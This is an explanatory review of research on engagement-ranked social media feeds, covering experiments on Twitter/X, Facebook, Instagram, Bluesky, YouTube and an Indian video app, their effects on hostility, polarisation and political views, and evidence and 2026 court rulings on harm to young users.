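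In an experiment reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,120 people and randomly varied how toxic the posts in the survey were. They defined "toxic" as rude or disrespectful enough to make somebody leave a discussion. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although they earned nothing by doing so.

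These clicks did not reliably show what people enjoyed. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further posts like the hateful one than to read similar neutral posts. Profanity made no clear difference to the amount they asked for, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a politer version.

### What Twitter's ranking added

People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts in any kind of feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured what ranking adds by comparing two timelines for each of 806 American adults. The researchers recruited participants in February 2023 through a website for paid online tasks, and accepted only people who followed at least 50 accounts and used Twitter several times a week.

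Each participant installed a browser extension that covered the page while it copied the first ten posts from their ranked timeline. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the posts, usually about twenty, with the two timelines mixed in random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like this on Twitter. If a post was political, they also rated its leaning, its hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

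The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average ranked post was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones.

| Rating | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
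| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24. They made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08. The pattern was similar when the language model GPT-4 rated the posts in place of the participants.

Readers felt slightly happier, by 0.12, after seeing the ranked posts, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the posts to make people happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankings bring users back.

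The last row of the table is evidence against treating engagement as a measure of what people want. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline, but participants liked the ranked timeline's political posts less than the ones they would have seen in a list of the newest posts.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of ranking. Unlike the chronological timeline, Twitter's ranked timeline could include posts from accounts the user didn't follow, so some of the extra anger may have come from those accounts. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study recorded their timelines only at particular moments.

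### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to build a third timeline from stated preferences. They gave each post 1 point if the participant wanted to see posts like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent, then kept the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile to political opponents than Twitter's ranked timeline.

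However, most of the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, so people who say they want less hostility may mostly want less of it directed at them. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between this timeline and Twitter's.

Milli and colleagues avoided much of this problem by breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility. The timeline then had far fewer hostile posts and didn't show people more posts from their own side.

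This is promising, but nobody used either timeline. The researchers re-sorted about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter had already chosen for engagement. They also had an answer for every post, whereas a platform would have to predict most answers from a small number of surveys.

### Replies and a vocal minority

More recent work on X suggests that replies may be part of the reason. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. They compared only posts from accounts the users followed, so strangers' posts can't explain the results. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and the researchers compared these with the values users said they held.

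The study used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30. The values the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, the correlation was still negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

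People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. Their replies matched their values less closely, and for Democrats the correlation between the two was slightly negative. Since X's formula favours replies, people who argue with posts they dislike may see more of them.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on little data. The analysis of people's reactions used 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of reactions, which would be about 65. A post can also clash with a reader's values without being hostile, as a polite post about tradition might.

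Bluesky is a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers could set the ranking themselves. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment that William Brady and others ran with 2,000 American users around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly gave each user a chronological feed, a feed ranked by engagement, or one that reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

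Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), another account of the experiment, gives a lower figure of 57.3% for political posts after the election. The engagement feed imitated those of the big platforms, whose real formulas may have stronger or weaker effects.

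Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with the toxic or highly emotional posts. A small group accounts for most of the extreme posts and most of the reactions to them. If a system treats those reactions as a sign of general interest, it will show the posts to many people who would never have responded to them.

### Do authors adapt?

People have a reason to write hostile posts if the feed shows those posts to more people, but there is less evidence about how they respond to that incentive. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network, where ranking by engagement filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that supported the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such things, and this overestimate was linked to a stronger intention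 to do so themselves. Intentions in a simulation are only weak evidence of what people would post under their own names.

Experiments on real platforms give mixed evidence about whether people copy the hostility they see. In a field experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from some users, whose own posts and comments became about 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less on Twitter. Part of this drop may be because people can't reply to insults they never see. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports that in two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, filtering changed what people saw but not how they behaved. The Bluesky users didn't significantly change their posting either.

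None of these field experiments tested whether authors respond to a larger audience. Authors write for all their readers, so changing the feed for a small fraction of them barely changes authors' incentives. If Twitter's authors had already adapted to the ranking by 2023, the chronological timelines that Milli and colleagues collected would have contained extra hostile posts, and the comparison would underestimate the ranking's total effect.

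### Does removing hostile posts reduce use?

In the field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 742 people installed a desktop browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension only recorded what people did for two weeks, then hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks without telling them. It hid anything that about three in ten people would consider toxic, which was 7% of the posts, comments and replies that group would otherwise have seen.

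Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%. People saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mostly social ones, where the extension didn't hide anything. A platform that removes hostile posts may therefore lose some business to competitors that keep them.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in India, run with a TikTok-like platform of about 200 million users that the paper calls TipTop. Two million randomly chosen users received random posts instead of a personalised feed, while another six million kept the usual feed, which the platform had built to increase time spent. Kalra classified political posts as toxic if they attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. Over a month, users who received random posts saw 27% fewer toxic posts but spent 35% less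 time on the platform.

Much of the 27% reduction in toxic posts comes from people seeing fewer posts of every kind. Users with the ordinary feed saw an average of 247 posts in the month, of which 19 (7.7%) were toxic. Users with random posts saw 212, of which about 14 (6.5%) would be toxic after a 27% reduction. By these averages, the ranking increased the share of toxic posts only moderately.

The average also combines opposite effects on different users. Those who had previously seen the largest number of toxic posts would have seen 38 in the month with the ordinary feed, and the random feed cut this by 49%. For those who had seen the fewest, the random feed raised the number from about 10 to about 13. The ranking had been showing hostile posts to people with a record of engaging with them, and partly protecting everybody else.

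Some users looked for the toxic posts that the random feed no longer showed them. They became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, so the number of toxic posts they shared fell less than the number they saw. The users most interested in such posts also cut their use of the platform the most and reported spending more time on other apps.

These two experiments suggest that hostile posts help to keep people on a service, but neither tested replacing them with something equally interesting. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues only hid posts, and Kalra's random feed removed useful recommendations along with hateful ones. More selective changes seem to reduce engagement less. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and others that moved hostile political posts down the Twitter feed without reducing likes or shares. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which altered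 the feeds of 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, also reports no loss of engagement. After the election, Bluesky users whose feed reduced the influence of extreme users reported enjoying the service more than those with the engagement feed did.

### Does the ranking favour one side?

Twitter's researchers studied whether its ranking helped the left or the right. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used a long-running experiment in which nearly two million daily active accounts had a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries they studied, the ranking increased the reach of the mainstream right more than that of the mainstream left. It also favoured right-leaning news sources.

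Several later studies had similar findings. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes audits that used sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. One audit ran 120 of them on X during the 2024 election and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most from recommendations to people who didn't follow them. Another found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues also found that X's feed amplified conservative content.

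A ranking can favour one side without favouring hostility, because a calm speech about taxes adds to a party's reach just as an insult does. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* describes one audit that comes closer to measuring division. Bandy and Diakopoulos found in 2021 that Twitter's ranked feed showed more posts from niche partisan accounts and fewer from sources that both sides used.

### YouTube and existing demand

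Results from Twitter may not apply to YouTube, which has long ranked videos largely by expected watch time. Anger that prompts a quick reply may not keep someone watching a long video. Studies summarised by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links on other websites, although many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations were leading viewers step by step towards political extremes. These findings suggest that much of the audience for these channels was already looking for them, as Kalra found of some users in India.

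Subscriptions aren't fully independent of the recommender, though. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking influences whom people choose to follow on Twitter, because they tend to follow accounts they have seen in their timelines. The same could happen on YouTube. If somebody discovered an extreme channel through a recommendation last year and subscribed, researchers studying only this year's viewing would count the subscription as the viewer's own choice. To find out how often this happens, they would need to track viewers from before they first saw the channel.

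## Do ranked feeds change political views?

People can see many partisan posts without changing their minds, so researchers have tested whether ranking affects opinions by randomly assigning people to different feeds and then surveying them about politics. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on attitudes. Smaller ones on X did find effects, but not on the same attitudes.

Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55 degrees. Opinions about policy are separate, because people can change their minds about immigration without changing how they feel about either party.

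### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed in place of the ranked one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. The researchers recruited more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram through invitations at the top of their feeds. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and participants answered up to five surveys.

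People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and were less active on them. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that some of them used TikTok and YouTube more. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, and posts from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences made up a larger share.

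None of these changes had a significant effect on affective polarisation, opinions on issues, knowledge of the election or turnout. One possible reason is that they offset each other. If insults and false stories both make people dislike the other party, a feed with fewer insults but more false stories could leave their feelings roughly unchanged.

Two related experiments changed the feed in other ways and also found no effect on polarisation. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for a group of users. It involved 23,377 people and found no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes it tested, including belief in false claims. Political news and information made up a small part of what people saw on Facebook, so even a large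 change to the feed may have changed little of the politics they encountered.

### The emergency measures

These experiments used an unusual version of Facebook's ranked feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using separate data on links that Facebook users viewed, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower from election day until early March 2021.

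Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59/0.76). By this rough calculation, the ranked feed would still have had less untrustworthy content, but by 22% instead of 41%.

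The true correction could be smaller or larger. The election came about 40 days into a 90-day experiment, so the emergency changes probably didn't affect all of it. But election falsehoods may have surged at the same time and hidden part of the changes' effect. The two studies also define "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while the experiment counted posts by users with at least two reports against them.

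Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This general caveat was fair, but readers could not tell from it that the ranking had changed partway through the experiment. Meta's role in the research was already controversial. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the collaboration, as saying Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, although Wagner also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers and categories makes such findings hard to replicate.

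The objection seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, but it weakens the finding on attitudes less. The group with the chronological feed saw over two-thirds more untrustworthy content than the group with the ranked feed, and this had no detectable effect on their views. It therefore seems unlikely that somewhat more untrustworthy content in the ranked feed would have changed the result, unless the emergency changes also removed other, more polarising material.

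### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments could test only what happens when people who are used to a ranked feed lose it. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the participants recruited by Gauthier and colleagues had been using the chronological one. The researchers could therefore test switching in both directions, without X's cooperation.

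They recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, whichever feed they had used before. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked one. The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it, in percentage points:

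| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Doesn't have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranked feed on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Switching it on also raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people supported.

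With this many outcomes, a few could be statistically significant by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21.

The asymmetry is probably real too, although a significant result beside an insignificant one doesn't by itself show that the two differ. The group that switched off was three times as large, so its estimate is more precise. Switching off changed the same index by 0.017, and the published p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off undid the effect of switching on, the figure would be about −0.12, well outside that range.

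### How following can outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Suppose Ana has always used the chronological feed and now switches to the ranked one. It shows her posts by a conservative activist she doesn't know, and she follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts. Ben has used the ranked feed for years and already follows several such activists. When he switches it off, he stops seeing recommended posts from strangers but still sees posts from the activists he follows.

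Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Among people who started on the chronological feed and let the researchers see whom they followed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't. There was no such difference before the experiment. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the types of account people followed.

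These comparisons use small groups. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names, and 599 participants from both starting groups recorded their feeds at the end. The researchers also didn't randomly assign anyone to follow an activist, so they can't show that following caused the change in opinions. A stronger test would be to switch the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again, and check whether people who had followed new accounts kept their new opinions while those who hadn't returned to their old ones.

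Experiments in which people stop using a platform offer some indirect support, because leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced polarisation. In another experiment, from 2020, leaving Facebook lowered reported support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results could have several explanations, because people who leave a platform also lose their friends' posts and everything else on it.

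### Who was on the chronological feed?

Another explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to a ranked one. The ranked feed is X's default, so most of the 24% without it had deliberately avoided it. They were slightly older and better educated, used X more often and were more likely to use it for serious news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry. But people who like to control what they see may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, so this explanation remains possible.

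Compliance is a smaller worry. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the researchers found 89% compliance among those whose settings they could check. People who ignore their assignment usually make an effect look smaller, but the estimates for people who complied were very similar to those for all participants.

The results may not apply to other platforms, or to X today. The experiment ran in summer 2023, about a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump, and X has since rebuilt its ranking models. Views changed mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly moved among Democrats, but the sample was too small to be sure of this difference. A feed that promoted liberal posts might have the opposite effect or no effect.

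### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes almost everything a person sees, but in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed exposure to only one kind of post. For the study, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension in summer 2024, before the presidential election. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of what participants saw before the intervention.

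After three days of ordinary use, the extension altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. A day after that week ended, people shown fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while people shown more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did (0.17 to 4.79).

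Surprisingly, a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. Both intervals reach almost to zero, so one effect may be much larger than the other. A few extra posts near the top of the feed may also matter more than many posts lower down. The results of the two experiments are still consistent in direction, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

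People also reported changes in mood when asked short questions in their feeds. On a scale of 0 to 100, people shown fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad, and people shown more were angrier and sadder by similar amounts. These effects were no longer significant by the final survey. The changes in feelings about the other party may also have faded in the following weeks, but the researchers didn't survey people again.

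### A longer trial on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested whether such effects last. It also used a browser extension, which altered people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for up to six months from September 2024. The study compared the platforms' usual ranking with five alternatives that favoured constructive posts, for example by moving up posts that show compassion or reasoning, or by adding articles from credible news outlets.

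On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees. People felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own. On the trial's combined index of affective polarisation, the average effect was only 0.027 standard deviations. Two alternatives had significant individual effects, each just over 0.04 standard deviations. One moved constructive posts up and insults and outrage down, and the other added news. A version that only moved constructive posts up had no significant effect, but its effect wasn't clearly different from that of the version that also moved hostile posts down.

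The trial found no effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news, even among people with extra news in their feeds. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 20 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X.

Both research teams compare their effects with the long-term rise in American affective polarisation, which has been about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades. By this measure, the longer trial reversed about two and a half years of the rise, and Piccardi and colleagues reversed three years in a week. The comparison gives a sense of scale but overstates the shorter experiment's result, because the national rise has lasted for decades and nobody knows whether the effect of one week's feed lasted a month.

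### YouTube recommendations

Videos might be more persuasive than short posts. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether slanted recommendations change viewers' opinions. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a website that looked like YouTube.

In the first three experiments, people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, for up to five videos. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, while for others the recommendations were evenly split. The researchers took the videos and the links between them from YouTube's real recommendations, but made the recommendations more one-sided than YouTube's own. The fourth experiment assigned people to a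 fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme.

The recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but they had little or no effect on opinions about the issue, feelings about the other party or trust in the media. The first video had some effect on people with moderate views, so the surveys could detect persuasion.

This is good evidence that one evening of slanted recommendations doesn't radicalise ordinary viewers. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small number of susceptible people. They also cite an experiment by Haroon and colleagues that followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users over a longer period. Nudging the recommendations towards balanced news changed what these people watched, but again had no detectable effect on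 their attitudes.

### Why the results differ

The findings of Piccardi and colleagues are compatible with those of the Meta experiments, although Science Media Centre Spain presented them as contradictory. The two sets of researchers changed feeds in different ways. Removing hostile posts can make people warmer towards the other party even if replacing the whole ranking doesn't, especially when the replacement brings in more posts from untrustworthy sources. The participants also differed. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened, while most of what people saw on Facebook in 2020 was not political.

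Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which views it measures. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed changed views on current events but not feelings about the parties. One reason they suggest is that many people have supported the same party for decades, while few had a settled opinion in 2023 about a criminal investigation still under way. If they had measured only feelings about the parties, as much of this research does, they would have reported no political effect.

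Some of the disagreement may be due to sample size. If two groups of *n* people each answer one survey, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about √(2/*n*) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. For an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, that requires about 17,400 people in each group. Surveying the same people before and after the change can reduce this number considerably, but it remains in the thousands.

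Effects of this size seem to be typical. In the peer reviews published with the Bluesky experiment, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, one referee warned that feeds usually change attitudes by much less than 0.1 standard deviations. The referee cited Levy's study of 17,635 people, which found an effect on affective polarisation of 0.03 to 0.06 and was among the larger results. The Meta experiments could therefore have missed an effect as small as the one in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The true effect on X of switching the algorithm on may also well be smaller than the 0.12 found, because in an experiment with only 1,206 people an effect has to look fairly large to reach significance.

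### What an experiment on individuals can't measure

Like the field experiments on hostile posts, these experiments changed too few people's feeds to change what people post. People with a chronological feed also saw posts by friends whose feeds were still ranked. Milli and colleagues note that the Meta experiments couldn't capture such indirect effects of ranking.

What the experiments leave out is easier to see in symbols. Let *Y*(*own*, *others*) be a person's level of polarisation, given their own feed and everybody else's. An experiment on individuals measures

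*Y*(ranked, ranked) − *Y*(chronological, ranked)

but the effect of ranking on the country is

*Y*(ranked, ranked) − *Y*(chronological, chronological).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average gap between people's feelings about the two parties is 60 degrees when everyone has a ranked feed. If only one person switched to a chronological feed, the gap for that person would be 59 degrees. If everyone switched, the average would be 55. The experiment would find an effect of 1 degree, although ranking adds 5, because the other 4 affect both groups equally and cancel out of the comparison.

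*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* predicts that its alternative rankings would do more good if a platform used them for everyone, because less polarised people share less polarising posts and because politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking. Its browser extension also couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place. These are sensible reasons to expect a larger effect, but no trial has tested the prediction, and the additional effect could be zero or negative.

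Researchers could get closer to the answer by assigning feeds by friend group or town, so that most of the posts people see come from others with the same feed. This would capture how friends influence one another, but it would still miss most of the effect on a senator or a national newspaper, whose posts go to readers in every town.

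## What have researchers and courts found about harm to young users?

In large experiments on social media and well-being, researchers usually pay people to leave a platform rather than change only the order of their feeds, and nearly all the participants are adults. The lawsuits over harm to teenagers therefore rest largely on other evidence, such as surveys, company documents and the testimony of doctors and teachers.

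### Paying people to leave

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. From those who would accept less than $102, they chose some at random and paid them that sum to deactivate, while the rest stayed on Facebook. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports that leaving freed about an hour a day and raised a combined measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. People who left also knew less about the news.

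*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) continued this line of research with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. It compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for only the first of those weeks. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, the closest group to teenage girls in these experiments. The researchers found this by exploring subgroups, so it needs to be replicated.

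People who leave a platform lose contact with friends there, messages and notifications as well as the ranking, so ranking could account for all of the effect of leaving or none of it. Ranking could even do more harm than the total effect suggests, if the benefits of contact with friends partly offset it. The study of Twitter by Milli and colleagues isolates ranking much better, but it recorded adults' reactions to single posts, which may be weak evidence about anyone's mental health a month later.

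### Facebook's arrival at colleges

In 2004 and 2005 Facebook opened to one group of American colleges after another. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect that other research attributes to losing a job. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The evidence suggests that the harm came mainly from students comparing themselves unfavourably with each other.

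This study meas
es the effect of a whole campus gaining access to Facebook at about the same time. The deactivation experiments don't measure this, because someone who quits Facebook on their own still has friends who use it, and may feel left out.

Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, after the colleges compared in the study already had access to the site. The harm therefore came from a site of profiles, photographs and lists of friends, with no ranked feed. This is good evidence that social media can hurt young adults without engagement ranking, but it doesn't show that ranking is harmless. A ranked feed could well lead users to compare themselves with others more often.

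### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested whether people use Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers more than they want to. Their experiment involved about 2,000 American adults who used Android phones.

One group could earn money by cutting its phone use for about three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still down by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks after they stopped, and by 12 in the next three. This lingering drop is a sign of habit, because people who used their phones only for that day's enjoyment should have returned to normal use as soon as the payments ended.

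Another group got software that let them set their own daily limits. They weren't paid to use it, yet they cut their time on the apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. That is hard to explain unless they expected to overuse the apps without a limit. The researchers fitted a model to both results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

The result fits the idea that people keep scrolling on impulse when, on reflection, they would rather stop. But the experiment didn't vary what the apps showed, and browsers were among the tempting apps, so we can't tell how much of the temptation comes from ranking.

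### The dispute over adolescents

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s, especially among girls. Other psychologists, including Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, accept that many teenagers are struggling but think the evidence for his explanation is much weaker than he claims.

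Much of the argument is about correlations. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge reply that this figure combines social media with television and computer use, and girls with boys. They report correlations of 0.15 to 0.20 for girls and social media alone, which would explain 2% to 4% of the variation. Their narrower comparison suits this question better, but it doesn't show that social media causes the harm. In a review of Haidt's book for *Nature*, Odgers (2024) argued that studies following teenagers over time tend to find that those who already have problems go on to use social media more.

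Age may also matter. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) followed 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21 and found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later only at ages 11 to 13 for girls, 14 to 15 for boys and 19 for both. Lower life satisfaction also predicted heavier use later. Averaging across adolescence could hide both patterns.

The experiments don't settle the question either. A meta-analysis by Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 of them and found no average effect distinguishable from zero. Haidt and the researcher Zach Rausch objected that many of the experiments lasted only days, so any withdrawal symptoms would mask the benefits of a longer break. This is a fair objection, and long experiments in which adults deactivated their accounts did find small benefits. None of the studies in this dispute randomly assigned teenagers to ranked or unranked feeds.

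### Two juries in March 2026

In March 2026 two juries decided cases about harm to young users. In one case, in Los Angeles, a young woman said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury found Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, liable for harming her mental health and awarded her $6 million. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge later refused to overturn the verdict.

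Meta appealed in July, challenging the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). YouTube appealed a few days later (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). The verdict concerns one person's history, and a jury can reasonably conclude that an app injured a particular user even if its average effect on users is close to zero.

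New Mexico sued Meta under a consumer-protection law, and the jury had to count the people under 18 who would have stayed off the platforms if they had been properly informed of the alleged risks. It counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. An Associated Press report carried by DRG News (2026) summarised the verdict as a finding that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation. However, the penalty was for misinforming young users, and the jury did not estimate how much depression the platforms had caused.

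### The New Mexico judge's findings

In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered the question of harm in a second phase of the trial. In his decision of 6 August, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026), he found that Meta's platforms were a cause of the state's youth mental health crisis and contributed substantially to it. He also found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and that these features harm teenagers.

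Zachary Ward, a health scientist who testified for New Mexico, estimated that 21% of the state's children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. The estimates were 26% for symptoms of depression and 40% for disordered eating among middle-school pupils.

Figures like these are called attributable fractions. The usual formula is

attributable fraction = *p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1))

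where *p* is the share of children exposed and *R* is how many times more common the problem is among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of children are heavy users and that a problem is 1.44 times as common among heavy users as among others. The formula gives 0.264/1.264, or 21%. But now suppose that half of the extra risk exists because unhappy children turn to their phones. The true *R* is then 1.22, and the fraction falls to 12%.

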